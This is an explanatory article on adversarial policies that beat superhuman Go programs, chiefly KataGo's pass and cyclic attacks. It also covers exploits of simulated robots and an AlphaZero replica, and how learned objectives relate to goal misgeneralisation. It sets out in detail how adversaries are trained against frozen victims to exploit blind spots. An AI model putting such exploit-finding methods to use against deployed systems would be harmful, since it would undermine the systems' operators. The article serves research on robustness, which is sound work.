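# Exploitable weaknesses in superhuman game-playing programs and what they show about learned objectives

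## How a superhuman Go program works and where its objective could lie

Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players at Go, chess and shogi. KataGo, an open-source program first described by David Wu in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) examined it. Yet KataGo has lost many games to opponents that human amateurs can beat. Those losses raise the general question of whether a system trained with rewards for one thing comes to pursue that thing. One interpretation is that KataGo learned to pursue something other than winning. Another is that it aims to win but misjudges certain positions. A third view is that nobody can tell which of these is true by watching the program play.

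The word "objective" could refer to several different parts of a Go program, so we have to decide which one we mean before making any comparison. The adversary is a program trained to exploit another program, the victim, which stays fixed during that training. An adversarial policy is a way of playing, within the rules, that is learned by training to make one particular opponent fail.

### The rules of Go

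Black and White take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 points, starting with Black. On each turn a player either places one stone on an empty point or passes, and stones never move after that. Stones of one colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group along these lines are its liberties, and when a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board. No move may recreate an earlier position, which prevents endless capture and recapture of the same stones.

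Even a large group usually needs two eyes to be safe from capture. Eyes are separate empty spaces that the group encloses. If a black group encloses only one empty point, White can fill all the liberties on the outside and then play on that point, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group encloses two separate points, White would have to fill both at once. A white stone on either point would have no liberty of its own, while the black group would still have the other point, so only the white stone would come off. Go players call a group alive if it can get two eyes and, with some exceptions, dead if it cannot. They rarely capture dead stones, since both sides can see what would happen.

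The game ends when both players pass in succession. Tromp and Taylor (2014), in *The game of Go*, give a scoring rule that a computer can apply without judgement. A player scores one point for each of her stones on the board, and one for each empty point that connects, directly or through other empty points, only to her stones. White usually receives a fixed bonus (the komi) for moving second, often a number such as 6.5 that rules out ties.

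Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp and Taylor allow this only as an optional shortcut, and without it the board is scored as it stands. If White has walled off a corner of 20 points with one hopeless black stone inside, human players would remove the stone and give White all 20 points. Without the shortcut, if both sides pass with the stone still in place, Black scores one point for it and the 19 empty points count for nobody because they connect to both colours. White therefore has to capture the stone to score the corner. Once no other move on the board is worth making, capturing it doesn't lower White's score, because a white stone on a white point scores the same as the empty point did.

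*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes one exception to this rule in KataGo's training: players did not have to capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory. KataGo's rules document defines a pass-alive group as one that the opponent could not capture even with an unbroken run of moves. Territory that a strong human would call secure can fail this test.

### How the program learns

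KataGo follows the AlphaZero method, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats AlphaZero as the framework for self-play learning and KataGo as the closest precedent for doing it efficiently.

A superhuman Go program is built around a neural network that takes a board position as input and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head estimates the result, which AlphaZero expresses as a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) and KataGo expresses as the chances of winning and losing. A program can play from the policy head alone, and Wang and colleagues judged that KataGo's policy head, without search, is competitive with top professionals. To play at full strength,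 the program also looks ahead.

It looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass through the tree, called a playout, starts at the current position and goes down move by move until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the result feeds into the averages of all the positions above it. At each step down, Wu's version picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

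$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined below that move, $P(c)$ is the probability from the policy head, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, and $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. When the playouts run out, the program chooses its move from the counts, usually the move with the most playouts. The standard measure of how much a program searches is the number of positions it examines before each move, called visits. Wu's test matches used 1,600 visits.

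The formula also shows how the search can overlook a good move. Suppose the policy head gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, and the moves already examined average a value of 0.8. Under Wu's settings, a move that no playout has tried starts with a penalty of about 0.2 relative to the position above it. Its exploration bonus is only 0.0011 times the square root of the number of playouts so far, so the search would need roughly 35,000 playouts at that position before it tried the move. The policy head can therefore cause the search to miss a good move for many playouts, though enough search will eventually find it.

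Training turns this machinery into a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself, choosing each move for both sides by tree search.
2. At the end of each game, ordinary code scores the final position by the rules. The outcome $z$ is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player to move.
3. For each stored position, training adjusts the network so that the value head's estimate $v$ moves towards $z$, and the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ move towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution of moves that the search arrived at.
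4. The updated network plays the next games.

The quantity that AlphaZero's training minimises in the third step is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term merely keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The loop works because search usually improves on the policy head's first suggestion. When the policy head learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better suggestions and improves on them again. Silver and colleagues began from random parameters and supplied no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

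KataGo keeps this design, with a slightly different loss for the value head, and adds many refinements. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. The value head's training signal amounts to a single win-or-loss result for a whole game, so if the program loses because it misjudged one region of the board, the signal doesn't identify that region. Wu therefore had the network also predict the final owner of every point and the final score, so that a misjudged region produces a large error at the points in that region. Removing these extra targets slowed learning noticeably in his comparison runs. KataGo thus got more direct feedback than AlphaZero on which stones would survive.

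### What KataGo's search maximises

AlphaZero's search works with the expected result and nothing else. Wu gave KataGo a second consideration, the size of the win, to make it more useful for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. If $x$ is the final score difference, then a win or loss contributes $u_{\mathrm{win}}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)$, that is +1 or −1, and the score contributes

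$$u_{\mathrm{score}}(x) = c_{\mathrm{score}}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score difference that the network predicts at the start of the search. The coefficient $c_{\mathrm{score}}$ was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 afterwards. The search maximises the expected sum of the two terms. On a forum for Go players, in the thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu (as "lightvector") used the word utility for what KataGo aims to maximise, and described it as the same sum.

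With a coefficient of 0.4, the score term always lies between −0.4 and +0.4, whereas a win and a loss differ by 2, so no margin could make a certain loss preferable to a certain win. When the outcome is uncertain, however, the score term can change which option is preferred. In an even position on a full board ($x_0 = 0$), for example, a certain win by half a point is worth about 1.01. A gamble that either wins by 19 points or loses by half a point is worth 1.2 if it succeeds and about −1.01 if it fails. The gamble has the higher expected value whenever its chance of winning exceeds about 91%, whereas a player who cared only about winning would never take it. KataGo approximates the score term from a predicted mean and spread, so its exact threshold would differ, but the calculation shows the rough size of the effect.

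KataGo's designers chose an objective that rewards points as well as winning, so a move that accepts a slightly higher risk of losing to gain a few more points is not evidence that training went wrong.

Wang and colleagues state that KataGo uses its additional outputs only to speed up training. This fits the output that predicts who will own each point. But according to Wu's appendix, the search uses the predicted score at every evaluation, so the score outputs influence which move the program chooses.

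### Where the objective could lie

Five parts of such a system could each count as its objective.

- The rule that scores finished games. This is ordinary code, and training does not change it. KataGo's training drew on several rulesets and gave the network the current one as an input. A modified Tromp-Taylor ruleset was the most common, and Wu estimated to Wang and colleagues that its share of the training data grew from a few per cent to perhaps 10 or 20.
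- The training loss. It rewards accurate predictions and faithful imitation of the search, and no term in it rewards winning as such. Winning enters indirectly, through the outcome $z$ and through the search that the policy head imitates. The nearest thing to a direct reward for winning in Wu's main run was a gate: a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before it could replace it.
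- The utility in the search. The designers write it down, and it sits outside the network. A forum user in *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022) lists separate factors for win-or-loss utility and score utility among KataGo's configuration settings, which suggests that anyone running the program can change the balance without retraining.
- The value head. The search can only maximise what it can estimate, and for most positions the estimate comes from here. Training pushes the value head towards the true outcome in the positions that self-play produces, and nothing guarantees its output anywhere else.
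- A goal that the network itself represents. Training might have produced some internal quantity that the network works towards when it suggests moves. It might equally have produced a very large collection of patterns and responses with no goal among them.

Winning takes a different form in each of the first four parts, so the claim that KataGo "wants to win" can be true of one and false of another.

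How the program divides evaluation between the scoring rule and the value head matters most for the losses. Wang and colleagues describe a tree search in which, when a playout reaches a finished game, the program takes the result from the game's rules without using the network. For every unfinished position, it relies on the value head. Early and in the middle of a game, nearly all the positions in the tree are unfinished, so nearly all of the search's information about winning comes from the network's estimates. The same applies to captures. If the search reaches the capture of a group, the program removes the stones as the rules require, and the value head then evaluates the board without them. If the capture lies beyond the reach of the search, the program can detect the danger only through the value head's evaluation of a board where the group still stands.

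Two consecutive passes end a game of Go, so a search can reach a finished game from any position within two moves and obtain its true score. A program that plays directly from its policy head, without searching, does not check the score this way.

### Exploitability and self-play

A player can be very strong on average and still have a habit that the right opponent could punish. Game theorists measure this by exploitability, which Wang and colleagues describe as the expected gain of a best-responding opponent over the value of the game under perfect play. For a player with strategy $\pi$ in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

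$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^{*}$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average payoff to an opponent who plays $\pi'$, and $v^{*}$ is that opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can score +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time, and $v^*$ is 0. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, averaging $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a game. Always playing rock would average 0 against this player, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. No mixture of the three can average more than the best of them, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 a game.

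In Go nobody can compute the maximum, because the game has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any adversary gives a lower bound on it. If adversary and victim play Black and White equally often and komi rules out ties, then $v^*$ averages to 0, and if the adversary wins nine games in ten, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8.

A high win rate would not be remarkable by itself, since a perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time too. Wang and colleagues say that the victim must have weak spots, because perfect play at Go is out of reach. They were looking for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. The rock-heavy player above belongs to such a cycle, since it beats constant scissors, which beats constant paper, which beats the rock-heavy player. When an adversary beats the victim but loses to opponents that the victim would easily beat,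 its success must come from something particular to the victim rather than from being better at the game in general.

In an idealised form, self-play gets rid of such weaknesses. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player chooses rock too often, the other plays more paper, rock stops working, and over time the averages settle at a third each. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

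Actual training falls short of this. AlphaZero's opponent is the latest version of the same network, not the average of all past versions, and each update is a small adjustment rather than a best response to any opponent. KataGo learns from a moving window of recent positions, which grew to about 22 million in the main run, so it can lose skills that recent games did not exercise. More importantly, both sides of a self-play game share the same blind spots. If the network wrongly judges a vulnerable formation to be safe, the side that could attack it also judges the attack hopeless and does not try it, so the games contain no evidence of the mistake.

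KataGo's self-play makes a full search on about a quarter of turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and it adds random noise to the policy at the start of the full searches only. It also begins games with randomised moves, and in 2.5% of positions it branches off to try an alternative move. Wu wanted the program to have some experience of positions in which both sides had played badly. These measures widen the range of positions, but the deviations are random rather than aimed at finding weaknesses, so they will almost never produce an attack that needs dozens of coordinated and apparently bad moves.

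Researchers had not settled how much non-transitivity to expect among the strongest Go players. Wang and colleagues report that Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) showed self-play may fail to converge in non-transitive games, whereas Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players become more skilled. If Czarnecki and colleagues are right, a program as strong as KataGo should be involved in few non-transitive cycles. But a weak player can beat KataGo, which counts against applying their argument to it without qualification. Go could still generally become more transitive with skill, with some exceptions.

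### Learned objectives and plain errors

The specified objective is what the designers reward in training, here chiefly winning the game. The learned objective is whatever goal the trained system pursues, if it pursues one. The two can differ because rewards depend only on behaviour in the situations that arise during training. If the winner of nearly every self-play game also had the larger connected groups, a network that pursued large connected groups would score nearly as well as one that pursued winning, and training would do little to favour one over the other.

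Such a difference leads to goal misgeneralisation when the system remains competent in a new kind of situation but uses its competence for an end other than the specified one. The imagined network would link its stones skilfully, get round the opponent's attempts to keep them apart, and lose the game in the process. An error of competence is instead a failure of skill, as when a program working towards a win loses because it wrongly estimates that a group is safe.

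A single losing move can often be explained either by a misjudgment of the position or by a different objective. Given a correct estimate of its chances of winning, a program should change its move if it had only misjudged the position, but not if it had a different objective. This test is hard to apply to KataGo because its search maximises a utility that Wu specified. A deviant objective would therefore have to be inside the network, either in the moves that the policy head suggests or in the value head's estimate of the chance of winning. If the value head turned out to track the size of connected groups in some positions, that could be called a wrong goal or a bad estimate of the right one, and the definitions alone do not settle which.

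## The attacks that beat KataGo

KataGo's self-play almost never produces a long, deliberate attack on a weakness that both sides share, so Wang and colleagues trained a second program to find such attacks. They released the first version of their work in November 2022 and the final version in July 2023. Their main target was a KataGo network with 40 blocks (small stacks of layers), the strongest one with a reliable public rating at the time. KataGo's developers have since replaced it, so the win rates apply to the networks of 2022 and 2023.

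### Training against a fixed opponent

The attackers limited themselves to feeding positions of their choice to KataGo's network and reading the output. They did not use the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

The training resembles KataGo's own, except that the adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues trained it only on positions where the adversary was to move, so that it would learn to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The adversary's value head therefore estimates the chance of beating this one opponent, which can differ greatly from the chance of winning against good play.

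The tree search needed a bigger change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy head, because the opponent is the same program. That would be a mistake here, so at every position $x$ where the victim is to move, the adversary's search gets the reply from the victim's network:

$$\mathrm{next}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a move sampled from } \pi^{v}(x) & \text{if the victim is to move}\\[4pt] \arg\max_{c}\,\mathrm{PUCT}(c) & \text{if the adversary is to move}\end{cases}$$

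Here $\pi^{v}(x)$ is the output of the victim's policy head. PUCT is the formula KataGo uses, except that its averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The adversary's network never trained on such positions.

Suppose White can set a trap that captures a large group unless Black makes one obvious defensive move. An ordinary search would soon settle on that move for Black and give the trap a value near −1. But if the victim's policy head gives that move only a 5% probability, the trap works in about 95% of the modified search's playouts, for an average value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The modified search can therefore find moves that work well against this victim but would fail badly against a competent player.

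Wang and colleagues call this the sampling variant. It closely models a victim that plays straight from its policy head, but it underestimates a victim that searches. Their recursive variant fixes this by running a tree search for the victim at each position where the victim is to move. If that search uses the victim's own settings, the simulated replies differ from the real ones only because of randomness in the search. However, this multiplies the computation by the victim's visit count. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move against a victim with 4,096 visits would need up to about 2.5 million evaluations for each move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much a better model of the victim would help.

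The adversary started from random parameters. Starting from the victim's weights would have broken the limit on access, and a random start also made the adversary more likely to find weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. But a random player loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it learns very little from the results alone. KataGo's extra training targets helped because the adversary could also learn from which player owned each point at the end, even in games it lost.

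Training against gradually stronger victims also helped. KataGo's developers publish networks from the whole course of its training, so the first opponents could be weak. In the longer of the two main training runs, the adversary began against an early six-block network and worked through nine more before it met the main victim. All of these opponents played without search, and the adversary moved on whenever it won more than half of its games. The main victim's search then increased in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

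The adversary's network had six blocks throughout, and it evaluates a position with about a fiftieth of the computation that the main victim's network needs. Wang and colleagues tracked computation as well as win rates because anyone could, in principle, beat KataGo by training a better version of it for longer, and they did not want to count that as an attack.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the main victim playing without search. Training it took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the 15,881 days that Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo needed at least. In their appendix, they rate KataGo without search at about the level of a top-100 European player, or a weak professional, which is lower than the top professionals they compare it with in the main text.

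FAR AI, a research organisation to which several of the authors belonged, describes the attack in *Pass attack*. The adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and then places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the program scores the board as it stands.

In a hypothetical game, Black, the adversary, owns a corner of 100 points. The other 261 points hold 90 white stones, 20 scattered black stones and 151 empty points that connect to both colours and so count for neither player. Black scores 120. White scores 90 for its stones and 6.5 for komi, and loses by 23.5 points. If White had captured the 20 black stones before the game ended, it would have had all 261 points and won easily. The exception for pass-alive territory doesn't apply because White's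 hold on the area is too loose to make it pass-alive. Two human players would have agreed that White had won, and Go players have disputed whether a loss that depends on computer scoring is a real failure.

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and in the other three it did not pass and won. After its last move in each game, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although a single pass would lose the game by an average of about 86. The adversary's value head predicted a 98.6% win rate, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games, so even a much smaller network could learn to judge these positions correctly.

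A small amount of search stopped the attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15.3% of games with the sampling variant and 87.8% with the recursive one. At 16 visits, even the recursive variant won only 8%, and at 32 or more the attack no longer worked. Search probably helps because it gets the true score when it tries two passes in a row.

Wang and colleagues also wrote simple opponents by hand. One played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible, and passed if KataGo had passed and a second pass would win. As White, it won 45% of its games against the main victim when the victim played without search. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to this program and to another that chose among all legal moves at random. None of these opponents did well once KataGo searched with 4 visits. Their wins usually depended on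 komi, so they almost never won as Black, whereas the trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

The attack was easy to patch. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could not play inside its own pass-alive territory, where it might fill its own liberties, and could pass only when it had no legal moves elsewhere. The patched KataGo beat the pass-adversary in all 1,000 test games. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Out of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, it won 456 when neither used search and 461 when both used 2,048 visits.

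But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. When no useful move remains elsewhere, KataGo should pass, but the patch can force it to play in the seki. In one position, the unpatched program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched one played, lost its stones and fell behind by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, that used such positions to win consistently against patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched version. They therefore had to test any later attack on both versions.

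### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from a random start against patched victims. It learned to capture cyclic groups, which are large groups whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. Without search, the patched victim lost all 1,048 games and the unpatched one lost all 1,000. With 4,096 visits, unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games, so the attack does not depend on the patch. If the two programs played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits.

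Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 processor, about 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. Most of that compute went to running the victim's search in the later stages of training. The adversary played about a million training games, fewer than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train the KataGo network it beat.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. They based this estimate on results between several programs and one program's record against professionals, and they assumed that strength is transitive. The adversary is an exception to that assumption, but the estimate is about KataGo's strength against normal opponents, where the assumption is more reasonable.

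A ring has liberties on the outside and in the space it encloses. To capture it, the adversary needs stones inside the ring to keep that space from becoming two eyes, and stones around the outside to cut the ring off from friendly groups. The adversary can then fill the remaining liberties. The ring's owner can escape by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group, and usually has plenty of time to do so.

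Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, analysed a typical game, and FAR AI's *Game analysis* reproduces his comments. Patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary played White.

- Moves 1 to 9. White opens with poor moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is already above 90%, and a human in a high-level match would also have a large advantage as Black.
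- Move 20. White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape (the "square four") that players would normally judge dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges, mostly on the second and third lines, so Black gains influence over the rest of the centre.
- Move 74. White begins to use the apparently dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it gradually surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have looped round and joined up to form a ring.
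- Move 189. Black can still save the ring with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and from then on it cannot save the ring.
- The rest of the game. Play goes on for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of making up what it has lost.

Pelrine thought that someone with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. He also suggested that White could surround the ring without much resistance because Black was strong enough in that part of the board to ignore several moves there, which is normally sensible. Wu suggested that networks of this kind judge rings badly, and that such groups very rarely come up in ordinary games.

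Capturing the ring can make up for a large deficit. Each captured stone can change the score by two points, because the opponent loses a point for the stone and the capturer can gain a point of territory, so capturing 50 stones can change the score by 100. Among the sample games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has very little left if the capture fails.

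An expert on the team examined ten of the adversary's losses. A ring, or a ring with one stone missing, appeared in all ten. In four games the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let it escape. This was partly because the sampling variant simulated a victim that did not search. That victim would leave the ring undefended, so in the simulation the capture could wait. The recursive variant found the right move in such cases. In the other six games KataGo broke through the encirclement, but usually with moves natural for any player finishing off a won game, so they are weak evidence that it had detected the danger.

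### How the attack developed during training

The adversary began attacking rings only later in training. Wang and colleagues saved copies of it at different stages, and their expert studied sample games from each stage. Its early wins came from a mixture of captures with no consistent pattern.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary developed a clear strategy. It let the victim build one huge group with few liberties and surrounded it with single stones that the victim could capture on its next move. It also started many kos, local fights in which the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The victim often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep it connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. The group was only sometimes a ring, and this version of the adversary won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

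From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against victims that searched. The expert thought its traps were too short. An attack on a victim with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, and many of the adversary's attacks had fewer. Towards the end of training, at around 500 million steps, it began to set longer traps and win consistently against searching victims.

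One of the weakest KataGo networks became harder to beat while the stronger ones were losing nearly every game. It did not seem to judge the threatened groups any better. When it was far ahead, it made many defensive moves, often unnecessarily, and some of them happened to save the group. Beginners also play this way because they cannot tell when a defence is needed. Strong players defend only where they think they have to, so they can lose a group they have misjudged.

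Other tests suggest that the adversary relies more on a learned routine than on calculation. It did best against patched KataGo when it used 128 to 600 visits, and more search did not help. It also won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it managed to build a ring.

### Why other figures are in circulation

Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the cyclic-adversary against several settings of KataGo. Later accounts picked different results:

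| KataGo version | KataGo's visits | Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 4,096 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 7.6% | 94% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 14.0% | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 14.0% | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 14.0% | 72% |

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) opens with 94 wins in 100 games using 8% of KataGo's compute, which matches the second row. It later gives 96% and 14%, which are the third row's figures rounded. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives the 72% from the last row. Summaries of the first version of the research, from November 2022, differ even more because Wang and colleagues had then found only the pass attack. Gleave and colleagues recall that some Go players doubted the pass attack was a real exploit.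 That objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures the stones on the board.

### How badly the adversary plays

Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, beat both adversaries, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. On a board with 361 points, he beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5.

These tests were slightly unfair to the adversaries, because their search still simulated KataGo's replies and so mispredicted Wang's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of him would have made much difference, because the adversaries also did badly against some KataGo networks they hadn't trained against. They also put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ended up at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

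A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the novice almost every time. Wang and colleagues had been looking for this kind of cycle.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few wins, and they are far below its results against KataGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still simulated KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000. At these settings, both programs win more than half their games against KataGo with 128 visits, and even the best human players almost never beat them.

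The adversary's low win rates against other programs could mean that those programs evaluate rings better than KataGo does, or that the adversary had learned details of timing and placement that worked only against KataGo. Pelrine's games help distinguish these explanations because he could adapt the strategy to each program he played.

### Human players who copied the attack

Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, without computer help during play. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was an 18-block one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the original victim. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, so that program was much more vulnerable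 than one would infer from the adversary's 6.1% win rate.

Pelrine's longest series was on KGS, under ordinary playing conditions, against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. Its operator had no connection to the research. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, the source of the figure of over 90%. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reported the 14 wins as games against KataGo, without mentioning that it was a custom version.

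Pelrine then gave the same bot handicaps of three, five and finally nine stones, which it placed before his first move, and he won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the bot's ring-shaped group but left many gaps, and the bot could easily have made the group safe or captured some of his important stones. It did neither, and resigned after he captured the group.

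Wang and colleagues showed Pelrine's game against KataGo in a conference talk. By about move 100 Pelrine, playing White, had a small group in the top right with a ring of black stones around it, and KataGo controlled about 50 more points than he did. He slowly surrounded the ring while KataGo passed up many chances to break out. According to the paper's notes on the game, at move 95 Pelrine had created a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake was therefore failing to defend the ring later, not building it.

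Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat other programs, including Sai and Fine Art. People had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. A program trained against KataGo discovered the cyclic attack, even though it is simple enough for people to learn from game records.

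## Exploits found in other game-playing programs

Researchers have found weaknesses in other game-playing programs too, though the cyclic attack could still be peculiar to Go or to the way KataGo learned it. The other programs range from clumsy simulated robots to a Go program of professional strength, and some of the attackers had abilities that no opponent has in a real game.

### Robots that fall over

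Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against frozen victims in *Adversarial Policies* before anyone tried this on KataGo. The victims controlled simulated robots in two-player games and had trained against random earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

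Strange behaviour alone did not have this effect, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. To test whether the runner fell because of what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced its readings of the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99%. It could still run to the line, so the readings of the adversary's body must have disrupted its movements. This looks like an error of competence rather than goal misgeneralisation, because a runner that falls over is not competently pursuing some other goal.

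Results in the other games were mixed. In humanoid sumo, where a player loses by falling, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the adversary controls only 15 of the numbers that the victim observes, compared with 24 in humanoid sumo. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

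Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. One trained against both kept most of its skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary. However, they won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness and left a more ordinary one.

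Wang and colleagues describe the robot victims as below human level and note that an adversary can often win in such games by causing small changes in the victim's actions. The robots are therefore good evidence that self-play can leave weaknesses, but they provide little evidence about whether a much stronger program would still have them.

### A replica of AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues attacked a much stronger victim. Their method resembles that of Wang and colleagues, but it also works in games with hidden information. In poker, for example, it calculates how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand, based on how the victim would have bet with that hand.

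They first tested the method on opponents against which they knew, or could safely assume, the best possible result. Against random play, it achieved at least 95% of the maximum in most games. Against a program that always raises in two-player limit poker, where the rules fix the bet sizes, it achieved 89%. The method can therefore fail to fully exploit even an extremely simple opponent.

One of the adversary's harder opponents was a proprietary Go-playing replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. On the same assumptions as for KataGo, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

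It is unclear how the adversary won. An earlier version of the paper showed a single finished board, which does not look like the result of capturing a large ring, and described the flaw as a mistake about passing near the end of the game. That resembles KataGo's pass error, but the two flaws can't be exactly the same, because the pass attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits, while this adversary won most of its games against an opponent using 800. The opponent could also have a weakness with rings. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after patching KataGo against the pass attack, and Timbers and colleagues may have stopped at the easier exploit.

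### Extra stones and older flaws in Go programs

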